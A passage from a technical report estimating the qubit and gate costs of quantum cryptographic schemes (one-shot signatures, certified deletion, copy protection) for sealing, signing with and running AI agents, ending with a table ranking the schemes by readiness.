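| 10 | 180 bits | 2,438 | 678 million | 761 million | 2⁹⁰ |

The smallest version offers no security, since its public key has only 16 possible values. The largest would resist the known search attacks. Signing the 256-bit hash of a contract instead of a single bit would require 2,950 logical qubits, according to their formula.

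To finish the 761 million gates of a signature without a mistake 90 percent of the time, a machine could make only about one error in every 7 billion gates. At a million logical gates a second, performed one after another, a signature would take about 13 minutes. Muraleedharan and colleagues call logical qubits the main bottleneck at present, and they designed their circuits to save qubits even where this meant using many more gates.

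The counts also leave out obfuscation, without which anyone could read the secrets in the public programs and forge signatures. Obfuscation alone would not secure the simplified design, because the cheat described earlier could still choose what goes into the circuit and copy a signing key by reusing a published public key.

Muraleedharan and colleagues found a second attack that works even without a published key. The attacker runs the circuit twice, splitting entangled pairs between the public-key inputs of the two runs. Both runs then produce the same random public key and identical signing keys, which can sign two different messages. The researchers suggest adding a scrambling step that leaves the honest input unchanged and spoils all others, but they have not yet found a suitable step or proved that one would work. This fix would also require obfuscating a quantum circuit, which is much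 less developed than obfuscating ordinary programs. Shmueli and Zhandry's original design avoids both attacks by using a secret permutation, but it needs larger circuits.

### Sealing an agent at rest

An agent with 10¹² parameters of eight bits each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Someone could encrypt it for certified deletion either by encoding every bit in qubits or by encrypting the file with an ordinary cipher and encoding only the 256-bit key in qubits. Bartusek and Khurana's method uses λ qubits per bit, with λ = 128 here. The compact method of Chung and colleagues needs slightly more than one qubit per bit for a file this long.

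| What the qubits protect | Method | Qubits | If someone breaks the cipher after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of the agent | One bit at a time | 10¹⁵ | The agent stays hidden |
| Every bit of the agent | Compact | 8 × 10¹² | The agent stays hidden |
| A 256-bit key | One bit at a time | 33,000 | Anyone who kept the encrypted file can read the agent |

In the certified-deletion experiment, 1,000 photons a second reached Bob's detector. At that rate, sending the key would take 33 seconds, and sending the whole agent by the compact method would take about 250 years. A cautious verifier who wanted 2,800 qubits per bit would need about 717,000 qubits for the key, which would take 12 minutes to send. The qubits that protect the key don't have to interact with one another, although storing them with error correction would add interactions.

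Using a short key reduces the number of qubits by a factor of hundreds of millions but gives up everlasting security. The encrypted file is ordinary data, so the host can keep it after deleting the key. Someone with unlimited computing power could then try all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys and recognise the one that produces a working agent, because almost all the others would turn the file into gibberish. In practice, a quantum search would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the file would stay safe until someone found a flaw in the cipher. The hybrid deletion scheme described earlier avoids this weakness by encoding the data itself in quantum states, but this again requires a large number of qubits.

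For a merger, the choice depends on how long the secret matters. If an old copy of the agent would be harmless after ten years, sealing the key may be enough. A rival who fears the agent could return at any time has a reason to choose the full version.

Chung and colleagues also showed how to make the certificates publicly verifiable without losing this efficiency. Their method assumes that a lattice problem called short integer solution is hard, so it doesn't need indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

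### Holding a one-shot signing key

A signing key needs far fewer qubits than a whole agent, but those qubits must keep their state until the agent signs. In Muraleedharan and colleagues' circuits, most of the 2,438 qubits are temporary working space. The stored key takes 2λ² + λ qubits, or 210 for λ = 10.

The right value of λ depends on how much the agent's counterpart relies on the proof. Setting λ = 12, with a stored key of 300 qubits, would be enough to push the known search attack beyond 2¹²⁸ steps. In Shmueli and Zhandry's proof, λ instead limits how often any efficient attacker succeeds, and the proof requires larger spaces than Muraleedharan and colleagues chose. With λ = 128 and the size recommended in the proof, the stored key would take about 263,000 qubits for a single-bit message.

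In their 2025 paper on linear quantum memory, Shmueli and Zhandry argue that designers should minimise storage because long-term quantum memory will cost more than the qubits a computer uses briefly during a calculation. Treating the public programs as black boxes, they reduced the key to a size proportional to the security parameter λ. They give no exact constant, but this suggests hundreds or perhaps a few thousand qubits for 128-bit security.

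In the plain model, the key's size depends on the assumptions. An almost linear size requires a function with exactly two inputs for each output, and Shmueli and Zhandry knew of no version with a security proof. Under a very strong form of the learning with errors (LWE) assumption instead, the key grows as λ², which is 16,384 for λ = 128 before any constant factor. *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) combines this work with the scheme of Huang and Vaikuntanathan. One of the resulting designs can sign the bits of a long message in parallel, which shortens the time the computer must maintain the quantum state.

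An agent might also get by with a shorter-lived memory. Each key can authorise its replacement, so the agent could make a new key every hour and sign it with the old one before the old one decays. After a year, others would have 8,760 extra signatures to check. Each renewal would also require the full signing computation, and an error in it could destroy the key.

### Running an agent as a protected program

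Running the agent in protected form is much harder than storing it. In the coset-state designs, the host feeds a superposition of passwords into an obfuscated program that contains the agent. Separating the agent's part from the password check to run it on an ordinary computer would expose the agent, so the whole calculation has to run on a quantum computer.

A model with 10¹² parameters performs about 10¹² multiplications and additions to produce one word. Each eight-bit multiplication and addition takes roughly 100 gates, so one word takes about 10¹⁴ gates. The host must run the program once for each of the two password lists and reverse each run to restore the quantum state, which brings the total to 4 × 10¹⁴ gates. At a million gates a second, one word would take about 13 years. A machine that performed a million gates in parallel could do it in under seven minutes, but it would have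 to make fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ gates.

Obfuscation adds further overhead. Cryptographers have mostly published how this overhead grows with program size, not measurements of working systems. Muraleedharan and colleagues report that in one early family of constructions, the obfuscated program grew as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original, and that later work reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a program of a million gates would grow to about 10³⁰ gates. With the most efficient recent method, the size grows only slightly faster than s, provided that there is a short mathematical proof that the two programs being compared are equivalent. Muraleedharan and colleagues judged even this overhead too large for their signature circuits.

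Another recent method makes the size of the obfuscated program grow only with the size of the part that must stay secret. This could suit one-shot signatures, where the secret is a key of a few hundred bits and everything else is public. It would do little for an agent, because almost the entire program consists of parameters that must stay secret.

If the host also has to prove deletion, this agent would need about 6 × 10¹³ stored logical qubits, because there are two program-length slots to encrypt, at about four qubits per bit in the most compact version. One-shot signatures would need only a few thousand.

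### Which schemes are closest to use

The table ranks the schemes by how soon someone might use them, soonest first. The order is a judgement based on the results above and the assumptions behind each proof.

| Scheme | Furthest result so far | Main things missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified deletion of a short key | Optical experiment without storage | Long-lived quantum memory |
| Quantum money and payment tokens | One-microsecond storage | Memory for many qubits at once |
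| Unclonable encryption of short messages | Proof using unentangled qubits | Long-lived quantum memory |
| Network weights sent as light | Simulation | Low-loss links, larger optical circuits, proof against joint attacks |
| Leased decryption keys | Proof from LWE | Error-corrected quantum computer |
| One-shot signing keys | Circuit with gate counts | Error-corrected quantum computer, practical iO |
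| Copy-protected keys and password checkers | Proof from iO and LWE | Error-corrected quantum computer, practical iO |
| A protected general-purpose agent | None | A security theorem, then vastly larger computers and cheaper iO |

The first three schemes already have security proofs and mainly need better memories. Making the weak-light protocol safe against a client who measures many pulses together requires a new security analysis, not just better optics.

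Leased keys require a quantum computer but not obfuscation, and some versions don't require a quantum link. Kalai and Raizes's scheme for certified deletion of stored files has similar requirements, and it also lets the client check periodically that nobody has stolen a file.

One-shot signatures and copy-protected keys have security proofs in the plain model, but nobody can use them until indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) becomes practical. Making it practical is partly an engineering problem and partly a mathematical one, because faster computers cannot make up for a method whose required computation grows as the fifth power of the program's size.

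The first obstacle to making a general-purpose agent uncopyable is the lack of a theorem showing that a host could not extract a second working agent from the machine running it. Without that theorem, engineers could build a machine that runs 10¹⁵ gates without an error and still not know whether it prevents copying.
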